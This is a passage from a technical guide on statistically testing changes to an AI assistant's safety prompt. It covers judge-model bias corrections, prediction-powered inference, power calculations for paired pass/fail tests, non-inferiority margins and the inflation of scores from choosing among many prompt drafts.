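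*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case in which judge error reversed a comparison. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, one small open-weight model was 4.8 points more accurate than another, but one judge's scores made it appear 12.7 points less accurate, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on the weaker model's answers and 0.09 on the better model's. Two prompts on one model should differ less than two models do, but safety prompts often change the features a judge looks at, such as the length, tone and form of a refusal.

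### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

If a team knows its judge's error rates, it can solve the equation for the true pass rate:

θ = (p + s₀ − 1)/(s₁ + s₀ − 1)

Epidemiologists developed this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, in 1978 to estimate how common a disease was from the results of an imperfect test. For the old prompt it gives (0.78 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 0.85, the true rate. To find the judge's error rates, people label a sample of responses that the judge has also graded. Lee and colleagues favor the method because it works even if the labeled sample and the suite have different shares of good responses, provided that those rates are the same in both.

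That condition fails when judge error depends on the prompt. If the team measures the error rates on the old prompt's responses and applies them to both prompts, it gets 85% for the old prompt and 93.5% for the new one. The formula divides the false gain by J, which increases it from 6.8 points to 8.5. In Fiedler's biology case, the same shortcut increased the false deficit from 12.7 points to 33. Measuring error rates separately for each prompt avoids this but takes twice as many labels.

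A small suite may not provide enough human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a team with unlimited judge grades still needs about 200 human labels to get an interval less than 10 points wide. A team can estimate the judge's specificity only from bad responses, and the new prompt produced just three. Even if the judge correctly marks all three as failures, its specificity could be as low as 37% (the one-sided 95% bound).

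### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also uses a random labeled subset but doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on that subset and subtracts the difference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for pass/fail labels.

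Suppose a team draws 400 benign requests from its logs, collects a response to each, and has the judge grade them all. People then label a random 40. The calculation goes like this:

1. **Average the judge's grades on the 360 responses that people didn't label.** It passes 281 of them, or 78.1%.
2. **Measure the judge's error on the other 40.** People pass 34 and the judge passes 32, because it wrongly fails three good responses and wrongly passes a bad one. Its pass rate is 5 points too low.
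3. **Subtract the error.** The corrected pass rate is 78.1 + 5 = 83.1%.
4. **Combine the two sources of uncertainty.** The variance of the judge's average is 0.781 × 0.219/360. The judge's errors are −1 three times, +1 once and 0 otherwise, so their variance is 0.0975, and dividing by 40 gives the variance of the correction. The square root of the sum is a standard error of 5.4 points.

A refined version called PPI++ gives less weight to a weak judge. It starts from the human pass rate on the labeled subset and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the unlabeled and labeled responses:

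θ = 85% + λ × (78.1% − 80%)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best value depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the human labels. Here it is about 0.53, which gives 84.0%. These are the results of each method on the same data:

| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 400 responses | 78.3% | 2.1 points, ignoring bias |
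| Human labels alone, 40 responses | 85.0% | 5.6 points |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | 82.4% | 7.0 points |
| PPI | 83.1% | 5.4 points |
| PPI++ | 84.0% | 4.4 points |

The estimate from the judge alone looks the most precise, but its standard error doesn't include the judge's bias. The sensitivity-specificity correction is less precise here than ignoring the judge. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI always has a smaller variance than that correction when samples are large.

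The benefit of PPI++ depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's grades and the human labels. With N responses in total and N(lab) of them labeled, the effective number of human labels is:

N(eff) = N(lab)/(1 − ρ²(1 − N(lab)/N))

In the example ρ² is 0.44, so 40 human labels plus the judge give about the same precision as 66 human labels alone. A judge with a ρ² of 0 would add nothing, and a perfect one would raise the equivalent to 400. Arawjo found in simulations that a judge becomes worth using at a ρ² of about 0.4, where the equivalent is roughly one and a half times the actual number of labels. Below 0.2, he advises using the human labels alone. For pass/fail grades, ρ² values of 0.4 and 0.2 correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43.

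To compare two prompts, the team applies the same steps to the difference in their grades on each item. It subtracts the old prompt's grade from the new one's, first using the judge's grades and then the human labels, and corrects the average judge difference by the average error. People have to label the same items under both prompts so that the correction covers judge error that depends on the prompt.

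The method requires the labeled items to be chosen at random. If people label only the responses that look suspicious, the judge's error on those is a poor estimate of its error on the rest. The team also has to tune the judge on data other than the labeled items. Even changing a phrase in the judge's instructions after looking at the labeled items makes the measured error too small. If the provider updates the judge model, the team has to measure its error again.

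Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per prompt, and his software reports nothing with fewer than 15. If the judge agrees with every human label in a small sample, PPI treats it as flawless. But a judge that agrees with people on 30 out of 30 responses could still be wrong on up to 9.5% of responses overall (again the one-sided 95% bound). For pass/fail grades, Arawjo works around this by adding two imaginary labeled items per prompt, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails.

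### High agreement and false positives

It is common but unsafe to run ordinary tests on a judge's grades after reporting a high kappa against some human labels. In the prompt-dependent example, the judge agrees with the correct grades 93% of the time over both prompts combined, with a kappa of 0.76, but none of the measured gain is real.

Arawjo simulated judges with many combinations of bias and random error, in comparisons with no true difference. On five-point ratings, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90 by several common measures, and it returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. This is probably because a judge with little random error gives precise averages, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant, whereas more random error can mask it. With pass/fail grades, a higher kappa did mean fewer false positives, but a judge with a kappa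 of 0.81 still produced a false-positive rate of about 37% in one of the high-bias cases.

Bias can also hide a real improvement. Arawjo constructed an example in which a developer adds style rules to an assistant's system prompt and compares 60 responses with and without them. The rules raise quality by 1.5 points out of 25, but they also shorten the responses, and the judge favors longer ones. The judge scores the new prompt 0.08 points lower, with an interval from −1.15 to +0.98. The developer then labels 15 items under each prompt without knowing which prompt produced which response. Agreement with the judge is high, at 0.83, so the developer might have accepted the judge's result. But the PPI correction changes the estimate to a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The data are synthetic, and the correction changed the verdict in only about 63% of repeated draws,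 so 15 labels won't always be enough.

He also found a false positive in real data. Six judges graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). Trained human raters had also scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.47). Kappa between the judges' average and a sample of the human scores was 0.66, which many papers would report as substantial agreement. Correction with 30 labels per topic raised the judges' p-value to 0.31.

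### Labeling the whole suite by hand

For a team with 40 items, labeling every response is simpler. One run of each prompt produces 80 responses, which people can read in a few hours if they are short. The effective-sample-size formula then gives N(eff) = N(lab), so the judge adds nothing. If people label only 30 of the 40 items and ρ² is 0.44, the judge's grades on the other ten raise the effective number only to about 34. Arawjo's software doesn't offer the correction for fewer than 50 items. A judge is more useful when there are hundreds of responses, as with repeated runs or samples from logs.

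Two shortcuts for rechecking the judge's verdicts introduce bias. If people recheck only the responses that the judge failed, they can raise the pass rate but never lower it. If they recheck only the discordant items, they will catch false gains and losses but miss any item where the judge passed both responses and one should have failed. A new wording that leads to refusals containing harmful details could go undetected this way.

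**Blinding.** Graders shouldn't know which prompt produced a response, because the person who wrote the new wording will tend to score unclear cases in its favor. The team can shuffle all 80 responses together and remove the prompt names. Graders may still recognize the new prompt if its responses repeat a stock phrase from it, so it helps to have a grader who hasn't read either prompt.

In double labeling, two people grade every response independently before discussing any. If each makes a careless error on 5% of responses, they will disagree on about 9.5%, which is seven or eight of the 80, and make the same mistake on 0.25%. If a third grader with the same error rate decides the disagreements, the final error rate falls to about 0.7%. This method doesn't correct a misunderstanding that all three share. The team can also include a few responses twice to check whether each grader grades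 them the same way both times, as *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) did with five repeated questions.

**Adjudication.** In *SalamahBench*, a third person resolved every disagreement. Bentley and colleagues used the rating that at least two of three clinicians gave, or the psychologist's rating in the one case where all three differed. Whatever the procedure, the adjudicator should record why the graders disagreed. If a grader misread the item, only the label needs correcting. If the rule was unclear, the team should rewrite it and regrade that item under both prompts, since regrading it under only one would introduce a prompt-dependent error.

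### Whether to keep contested items

Anthropic defines a good test case as one where two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and it advises refining those that don't meet this standard. That is sound advice when the rule is ambiguous, but sometimes people really disagree about what is safe. Judging by the ratings that Li and colleagues and Jafari and colleagues collected, they disagree most about borderline requests and some of the most serious subjects. Dropping such items would make a suite easier to grade, but it would leave out many of the requests that a safety prompt is meant to handle.

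Dropping items after seeing the results is worse, because the team can remove the ones that hurt its preferred prompt. If the team has to drop an item, it should decide without knowing the scores and remove the item for both prompts.

A better approach is to keep contested items and calculate the result under each reading. Suppose that in two of the example's five gains, the new prompt's response refuses but names the type of tool the customer would need. A lenient grader passes both, and the new prompt leads 37 to 34. A strict grader fails both, and the lead shrinks to 35 to 34, with three gains and two losses.

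The team could instead score each response by the share of graders who passed it and compare the averages with a paired t-test, as for repeated runs. This uses all the labels, but Jafari and colleagues warn that an average of conflicting standards may match nobody's judgment. If the choice of prompt depends on which standard the team adopts, more labels won't settle it, and whoever is responsible for the product's safety policy has to choose the standard.

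## How large a change a small suite can detect

The number of items limits what a suite can show, however good the labels are. The team in the example could have calculated before running anything that a 40-item suite would probably miss a gain of 7.5 points. A power calculation gives the probability that a test will detect a true change of a given size. The same calculation can be reversed to find the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true change that the test would detect with a chosen probability, usually 80%. In the example, this is about 17 to 19 points, more than twice the gain the team saw.

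### Deriving the formula

Let δ be the true change in pass rate and s the standard error of the measured change. A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a result significant when the measured change is more than 1.96s from zero. The measured change varies around δ with a standard deviation of s, and 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. The test therefore has 80% power when δ is 0.84s beyond the threshold:

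δ = 1.96s + 0.84s = 2.80s

With n items, s is √(V/n), where V is the variance of the paired difference on a single item. Substituting this gives the minimum detectable effect, and solving for n gives the sample size:

δ = 2.80 × √(V/n)

n = 7.85 × V/δ²

For 90% power the constants are 3.24 and 10.5, so the team needs about a third more items. Because δ is squared, detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many items.

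With one run of each prompt, V is q − δ², where q, the discordance rate, is the share of discordant items. To detect a 3-point change when 10% of items are discordant, V is 0.10 − 0.0009 = 0.0991 and n is about 864. Leaving out the small δ² term gives 872, so the suite needs roughly 870 items either way.

In the running example, q is 7/40, or 17.5%. The minimum detectable effect is 18.2 points if δ in V is set to the measured change, and 18.5 points if δ² is left out. Strictly, δ in V should be the minimum detectable effect itself. Solving for it gives δ = 2.80 × √(q/(n + 7.85)), or 16.9 points.

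That last version produces this table:

| Items | Minimum detectable effect, 10% discordant | Minimum detectable effect, 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | none |
| 40 | none | 18.1 points |
| 100 | 8.5 points | 12.1 points |
| 200 | 6.1 points | 8.7 points |
| 500 | 3.9 points | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points |

Studies that look for small effects use samples of this size. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which searched for biases that models fail to mention, used McNemar's test on 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs and found effects of 1.5 to 6.0 points.

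A discordance rate estimated from a small pilot is uncertain. If 7 of 40 items are discordant, the Wilson interval for the rate is 9% to 32%, so detecting a 5-point change could take anywhere from about 270 to 1,000 items. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends adding a margin for this reason, and setting δ to the smallest change that would alter the decision rather than the change the team hopes to see.

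The table also assumes independent items. Qiu calculated that 40 programming tasks drawn from two repositories provide about as much information as 26 drawn at random. The loss can be much larger when a difference is concentrated in a few topics. Kotawala found that detecting a 6.6-point difference between two models on MMLU-Pro would take 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 after allowing for the test's 14 subject categories. An edit aimed at one type of request could have a similarly uneven effect.

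### Where the normal formula misleads

For 40 items with 10% discordant, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 12.8 points. That is impossible, because gains minus losses can't exceed the share of items that change. The same is true of both entries for 20 items, which is why the table shows "none".

An exact calculation avoids this. The number of discordant items follows a binomial distribution, and so does the number of gains among them. The power is the total probability of the significant outcomes. A mid-p test result can be significant only if there are at least five gains. With 40 items and 10% discordance, five or more items change only 37% of the time, so the power is at most 37% even if every change is a gain. With 20 items, the maximum is 4% at 10% discordance and 37% at 20% discordance.

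Where the formula gives a possible answer, it is fairly accurate for the mid-p test. With 40 items, 20% discordance and a true change of 18 points, the mid-p test has an exact power of 80%, while the stricter exact McNemar test has only 68%. With 100 items and 10% discordance, the mid-p test detects a change of 8.5 points 83% of the time. The formula also works on real data with larger gaps and samples. Kotawala took three pairs of models that differed by 6 to 10 points, calculated the required number of questions, and drew that many at random 1,000 times. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the draws.

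The old prompt's pass rate also limits how much an edit can improve it. If the prompt's true failure rate on requests like these is 15%, no edit can raise the pass rate by more than 15 points, which is less than the suite's minimum detectable effect. Even a new prompt that never failed would produce a significant result on only 74% of newly drawn 40-item suites.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) describes an experiment that ran into this limit. The experiment compared methods for rechecking a model's answers on 60 math problems, but the model had answered only four wrongly in the set used to test the rechecking signals. A method that corrected all four and introduced no new errors would have had an exact p-value of 0.125. Counting the errors beforehand would have shown that the comparison couldn't reach statistical significance.

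Sethi also calculated the exact test's power with 60 items when no item gets worse. The test has an 8% chance of detecting a true improvement of 5 points, a 56% chance for 10 points and a 90% chance for 15 points. The paper gives 10 points as the minimum detectable effect because a gain of six items out of 60 is the smallest that can be significant. By the usual standard of 80% power, the minimum is about 13 points.

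### What repeated runs add

When the team runs each prompt K times, V splits into item-sampling noise and run-to-run noise, as it does for a single pass rate:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²(old)/K + σ²(new)/K)/δ²

Here ω² is the variance across items of the true change in pass probability. The two σ² terms are the average run-to-run variances of the old and new prompts.

Miller gives two examples, both with ω² equal to 1/9. In the first, which has no run-to-run noise, an evaluation needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points, which led him to suggest that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. In the second, which has 198 questions and a run-to-run variance of 1/6 for each model, going from one run to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. However, the 1/9 comes from a miscalculation in his worked example on pairing. With the correct value of 1/12, the first evaluation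 needs 727 questions, and the minimum detectable effect in the second falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points.

Extra runs usually help a regression suite less because fewer of its items are borderline. In the earlier case with ten unstable items out of 40, running each prompt five times lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 17 points to 13. Adding more runs would never bring it much below 12.

### A calculator shortcut that halves the answer

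Many sample-size calculators handle only independent groups. Kotawala showed that multiplying their answer by 1 − ρ, to account for the correlation ρ between the two sets of scores, can give half the number a team needs.

In Kotawala's example, the pass rates are 65% and 60%, the correlation is 0.30, and the paired formula requires 1,028 items. A mistaken shortcut takes a calculator's figure of 736 per group and multiplies it by 0.7 (1 minus the correlation), which gives 515. This is too low because 736 reflects the variance of one set of scores, while the difference between two sets includes variance from both. On 40 real comparisons between models, the shortcut's answer was almost exactly half the correct one. Kotawala doesn't claim that published studies often make this mistake.

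He lists Cohen's textbook formula, G\*Power and R's pwr package as sources of the 736, and the Python package statsmodels as giving 1,471, which leads to a nearly correct 1,030. With 736 items per group, an unpaired test would have only about 51% power, so a calculator set up properly for two groups should return roughly 1,471. It would be wise for a team to enter these pass rates into its tool and see which number it gets, rather than rely on his list.

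Using a calculator designed for paired data is simpler. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains how to use G\*Power's exact routine for McNemar's test. The routine takes the discordance rate and the odds ratio (here, gains divided by losses).

### Why significant results from weak tests exaggerate

Suppose the new prompt fixes 12.5% of requests like these and breaks 5%, for a true improvement of 7.5 points. The mid-p test would detect it on only 16% of 40-item suites. A significant improvement needs at least five more gains than losses, so every significant improvement would be at least 12.5 points. The average would be 17 points, more than twice the true improvement.

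This can happen without anyone making a mistake. When the true change is well below the threshold for significance, only samples that overstate it by chance reach the threshold. Jarmak notes that a significant result of this kind can be a much less reliable guide to the size of an effect than its p-value suggests. A team that reports a 17-point improvement from such a small suite should expect a smaller one when it tests new items.

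Large apparent gains can also shrink when the same items are rerun. In Jarmak's test of coding agents, one configuration led another by 0.054 on five tasks, with a lead of 0.300 on one task. After three runs of each configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035 and the lead on that task was zero. Most of the original lead came from an unusually low score for the trailing configuration.

Calculating power from the observed change after the test adds nothing to the p-value. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives a power of about 50%, whatever the suite or the prompts. A power calculation is useful when it is done before the results are in, with δ chosen based on the decision the test will inform.

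### The case for starting with 20 to 50 tasks

Anthropic advises teams to start testing with 20 to 50 tasks rather than delay because they think they need hundreds. It argues that early changes to a system often have large, obvious effects, so a small sample is enough. Waiting also makes tests harder to write, because the team has to work out the requirements from a live system.

A small suite can detect a change if the change is large enough. When every item that flips does so in the same direction, the mid-p test has 80% power to detect a change of about 31 points with 20 items, 16 points with 40 and 13 points with 50. Early edits can easily have effects that large. In Commey's experiment, generic rules made one model fail 17 of the 26 items it had passed.

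*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested this by deliberately damaging a prompt. On two sets of 60 support tickets, removing key safety constraints cut the share of responses that followed policy by 97 and 93 points. Ten tickets would have been enough to detect drops that large. A subtler edit, which changed how the system routed tickets, lowered that share by 8 and 2 points. The release check rejected the edit on both sets, but a 2-point drop is about one ticket in 60, which could easily be chance. A check that blocks such small drops will also block many harmless edits.

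The argument is weaker once a team has refined a safety prompt for months. Most edits then fix one or two known failures, and the old prompt fails too few items for a large improvement to be possible. Anthropic says that more mature systems may need larger and harder tests to detect smaller effects. A small suite can still catch serious breakage, but a good score is weak evidence that a subtle edit did no harm.

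### The Claude Code length limit

The Claude Code prompt change of April 2026 had a small effect in a mature product. Anthropic was preparing the coding tool for a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write long answers. Among other measures, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail.

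After several weeks of internal tests with no regressions, Anthropic released the new prompt with Opus 4.7 on April 16. By then it was investigating complaints about the tool's quality. Some of them came from two earlier changes, one that lowered how long the model reasons by default and one with a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. These changes and the new prompt hurt quality for different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

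During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reverted the prompt on April 20. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promises a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that could make the model less capable.

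The public account doesn't show whether the original tests missed the 3% drop because they had too few cases or because they covered too little. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concluded that the tests were "too narrow", but that is its interpretation. Anthropic gives no number of test cases or confidence intervals, and doesn't say whether 3% means percentage points. If it does, and if 10% of cases were discordant, a test would have needed roughly 870 independent cases to detect the drop with 80% power. A suite with several hundred relevant cases could therefore have missed it, as could one with many thousands of cases that didn't test the affected behavior. The drop might also be partly chance, since it appeared on one evaluation out of several, though its appearance in two models makes that less likely.

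### Why "no significant drop" is not evidence of safety

If a team accepts every edit unless the suite shows a significant drop, a smaller suite makes it easier to release a harmful edit. Suppose an edit breaks 10% of requests and fixes none. On 40 items, the mid-p test would miss the drop 63% of the time. On the 15 benign items alone, it would miss a 10-percentage-point increase in over-refusal 99% of the time.

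*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares the "no significant drop" rule with a non-inferiority test. For that test, the team decides in advance on a margin, the largest drop it would tolerate, and releases the new version only if the data rule out a larger drop. In the paper's example, an update lowers a score by 20 points, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10. The "no significant drop" rule releases the update 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority test releases it 0.08% of the time.

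The contrast is sharper in their simulations. With 32 groups of 512 test cases each, releasing on "no significant drop" let a harmful update through 99.7% of the time, against 2.6% for an exact non-inferiority test. The update was harmful in only one group, where it was 2.2 points worse and the margin was 2 points, so hardly any test could have detected the 0.2-point excess. The correction for testing 32 groups also made a drop harder to detect. With a single group, the figures were 92.7% and 2.9%.

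A study can't always distinguish no effect from one too small to detect. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how stored memories drift between models, found a non-significant effect of 0.009 with 172 cases, but its minimum detectable effect was about 0.033. According to the paper, the result fits a small real effect at least as well as no effect, and detecting an effect of the observed size would take 10 to 15 times as many cases.

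### A non-inferiority test on the example

Suppose the team decides before the test that it will tolerate a drop of at most 5 points in the overall pass rate. A non-inferiority test at the 5% level compares this margin with a one-sided 95% lower bound, which uses 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. With the Bonett-Price adjustment, the estimated change is +7.1 points and the standard error is also 7.1:

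lower bound = 7.1 − 1.645 × 7.1 = −4.5 points

The new prompt narrowly passes. At a stricter significance level of 2.5%, the bound is −6.7 points and the prompt fails. The team therefore has to choose both the significance level and the margin in advance.

Overall success could still hide more over-refusal, so the team should test each group of items. Suppose again that all five gains are harmful requests and both losses are benign ones, and that the team allows a drop of 5 points on harmful requests and 10 on benign ones:

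| Items | Adjusted change | One-sided lower bound | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 harmful | +18.5 points | +3.5 points | −5 points | passes |
| 15 benign | −11.8 points | −30.5 points | −10 points | fails |

The team should not release the new prompt on this evidence. When both groups have to pass, each test can use the full 5% level. Zhang and colleagues prove that an unacceptable version still gets through at most 5% of the time, because it would have to pass the test for the group it harms. But a good prompt is more likely to fail when it has to pass more tests.

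Fifteen benign items are too few for this test whatever the result. Even if none of them got worse, the exact bound would still allow a loss rate of up to 18%. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 items with no losses. If the prompts are equally good and 10% of items are discordant, 80% power requires about 62 items for a margin of 10 percentage points and about 250 for a margin of 5.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested updated classifiers of handwritten digits with only 35 to 37 cases per digit and a margin of 3 points. Every candidate failed, including some that were more accurate on average than the old model. Their test was also very conservative. At that sample size, a new model would have had to score about 38 points higher than the old one to pass, which was impossible because the old one was already about 95% accurate. A paired test designed for pass/fail scores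 needs fewer cases, but a suite this small still couldn't support a 3-point margin.

Small allowed drops can also add up. Five releases in a row, each 5 points worse than the last, would lower the pass rate by 25 points without any of them exceeding the margin. To prevent this, a team can compare every new prompt with a fixed reference version as well as with the current one.

### When the result is inconclusive

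In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) proposes three verdicts for tests of AI agents: pass, fail and inconclusive. If the team requires a pass rate of at least 85%, the new prompt's result is inconclusive, because its Wilson interval runs from 80% to 97%, which includes rates above and below 85%.

An inconclusive result shouldn't count as a pass. If the edit fixes a serious problem, the team might still release it to a small share of users and watch the logs. If it only improves the wording, keeping the old prompt does little harm. The team could also collect more data, but it can't keep adding items until the result looks good, because each extra look adds another chance of a false positive. A sequential test, which sets its stopping rules in advance, allows repeated looks. Bhardwaj reports that one reduced the number of trials by 78% in his experiments.

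### Letting one severe failure block a release

Some failures are so serious that a single one should stop a release. If the assistant gives a suicidal user detailed instructions for suicide under the new prompt, the team doesn't need a significance test to know the response is unacceptable. A blocking rule makes sense for a short list of such items, so that improvements elsewhere can't offset a failure on one of them.

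The rule gives little information about how often the failure happens, so its strictness depends on the number of items and runs. If there are ten critical items and the model handles each correctly 99% of the time, one run of all ten has a 10% chance of at least one failure, and five runs have a 39% chance. A team has to fix the number of runs in advance, or it could pass a prompt by running it fewer times.

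An unsafe prompt can still pass every run. A prompt that fails one critical item 5% of the time has a 77% chance of passing that item in five runs. More runs catch more of these failures, but they also block more prompts that fail extremely rarely. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure would do and how many people will send such requests.

A person should read the failed response before the rule blocks a release. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of good responses, five runs of ten items (50 responses) have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The team should also run the old prompt on the same items the same number of times. If the old prompt fails as badly, rejecting the new one leaves users with the same failure, and the team needs a fix for both.

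## Choosing among many prompts and overfitting to the suite

A team rarely finds the right wording on the first try, so the prompt that passed 37 items may be the best of ten drafts. If so, its score is probably too high. The team may have picked a draft that scored well by luck. Some items may be in the suite only because they failed once, and such items tend to pass on a rerun even if nothing has changed. The edit may also work on these 40 requests but few others.

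### How much luck adds to the winning score

Suppose ten drafts all have a true pass rate of 85%. On 40 items, each draft's score has a standard error (SE) of √(0.85 × 0.15/40), or 5.6 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors, or 8.7 points, above 85%, because 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution.

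Scores on the same items are usually correlated, because an easy suite raises all of them. If any two drafts' scores have correlation ρ, each draft's error splits into a part that all the drafts share, with variance ρ × SE², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ) × SE². The shared part has no influence on which draft wins, and it averages zero over many suites. Only the draft's own part adds to the winner's score:

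expected excess = κ × SE × √(1 − ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, the excess for ten drafts is 6.1 points. These are the figures for other numbers of drafts:

| Drafts | κ | Excess, independent scores | Excess, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6.6 points | 4.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 10.5 points | 7.5 points |

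The normal approximation slightly overstates the excess here because no draft can pass more than 40 items. An exact calculation for ten independent drafts gives an excess of 8.1 points, or an average of 37.2 passes for the winner. So if the new prompt in the example was the best of ten such drafts, the team should expect about 37 passes even if no draft improved on the old prompt.

In practice, drafts differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for that part. Let s be the standard deviation of the drafts' true pass rates and e the standard deviation of each draft's own error. On average, s²/(s² + e²) of the winner's lead over the average draft is real. With a correlation of 0.5, e is 4.0 points. If s is 3 points, the winner leads by 7.7 points, of which 2.8 are real and 4.9 are luck.

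It therefore makes sense to pick the top scorer but not to trust its score. Trying several drafts can also help. In one experiment in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), using validation data to choose among five variants gave significantly better prompts than accepting every edit (p = 0.0014). Testing a single variant before accepting it showed no significant benefit (p = 0.44).

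Hu and Tang measured the inflation by having small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving math problems. In each round the model wrote four versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a selection set that stayed the same throughout. When that set had 16 items, the final instruction's score on it was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 other items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

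After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites improved on the current instruction. When most edits do harm, a small measured gain is more likely to be luck, and Hu and Tang show how to allow for this. Suppose past edits lowered the pass rate by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. For a single draft and a paired standard error of 6.5 points, the measured gain must exceed 2 × 6.5²/3², or 9.4 points, before the best estimate of the true change is positive. The example's gain of 7.5 points falls short, so the best estimate is a loss of 0.3 points. A team needs records of past edits, checked on new items, to estimate this average and standard deviation.

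Luck can also give a worse prompt the highest score. Arawjo tested eight prompts for sorting support tickets on 120 tickets, using a one-billion-parameter model. He then drew 20 of those tickets at random 5,000 times and picked the highest-scoring prompt each time. In 43% of the draws, that wasn't the prompt that did best on all 120. Picking a prompt at random would be wrong seven times in eight, so testing on 20 tickets was still much better than not testing.

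### Items that joined the suite because they failed

Suppose a borderline request fails 30% of the time under the old prompt. It fails once in real use, someone notices, and the team adds it to the suite. If the team then reruns it without changing the prompt, it has a 70% chance of passing. This is regression to the mean, in which a result selected for being extreme tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

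With five such items, a useless edit would appear to fix 3.5 of them on average. All five would pass 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and five gains with no losses are just enough for a significant result on the mid-p test. The error comes from comparing the new prompt's run with the recorded failures. If the team reruns both prompts, each item has a 21% chance of showing a gain and a 21% chance of showing a loss, so neither prompt has an advantage.

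Collecting failures also adds unstable items to a suite. If 20 requests always fail and 200 fail 10% of the time, one pass through all of them produces about 40 failures, half of them from the 200 requests that usually pass. If the team adds those 40 to its suite and reruns them with the same prompt, about 18 will pass.

Rerunning only the failures in an existing suite causes the same bias. In the earlier example, four items always fail and ten pass 80% of the time, so the old prompt fails six items on average. If those six were rerun, about 1.6 of them would pass, and the score would seem to rise from 34 to 35.6.

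The remedy is to run each new item ten times under the old prompt before changing the wording, and to use those results as the baseline, leaving out the original failure. Five new items take only 50 extra responses. An item that fails 30% of the time has only a 3% chance of passing all ten runs. If a harmful request passes all ten, it should still stay in the suite, because the original failure was real.

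Items that move into the suite from a capability test, because the system now passes them, have the opposite problem. If an item passes 70% of the time and joins after a lucky pass, it will fail 30% of later runs, and those failures will look like regressions.

### Edits that fit only the reported request

To stop the vicious message about a neighbor from the earlier case, the team might add the line "Never insult a customer's neighbors". That item may then pass every time, but the assistant may still write such a message about a coworker. Running the suite more times can't reveal this, because the fix does work on the item that prompted it. A broader rule against demeaning private individuals would cover the coworker, but it might also make the assistant refuse to write a firm complaint to a noisy neighbor.

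*TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls such narrow additions "case patches". The paper studies prompt optimizers, programs that use a language model to write and revise prompts. When a prompt gets examples wrong, an optimizer may add an instruction for one word or number instead of a general rule. One of the paper's examples, for a counting task, is a rule to count tomatoes as vegetables. Over many rounds, these patches make the prompt long but not much more useful.

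Fu and colleagues used optimizers to improve prompts on three tasks, such as logic puzzles with three objects, then tested the prompts on related tasks, such as puzzles with five or seven objects. In 14 of 24 comparisons, prompts from TextGrad, a popular optimizer, scored below a fixed prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. TextGrad had worked with a different model from the four in the test, so the change of model may explain some of the shortfall.

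### How much of a gain survives on new items

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment. The agent searches a document collection and writes reports with citations, and language-model judges score the reports from 0 to 1. An optimizer called GEPA used failures on 24 training tasks to rewrite the agent's prompts, then chose the best of seven candidates based on 24 validation tasks. The experiment then compared the chosen candidate with the original prompt on 500 test tasks. No topic appeared in more than one of the three sets.

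The winning prompt gained 0.202 on the validation tasks but only 0.079 on the test tasks (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). Two repeat runs gained 0.290 and 0.147 on validation, and 0.130 and 0.112 on test. All three runs produced real improvements, but the validation scores overstated them by a factor of two on average.

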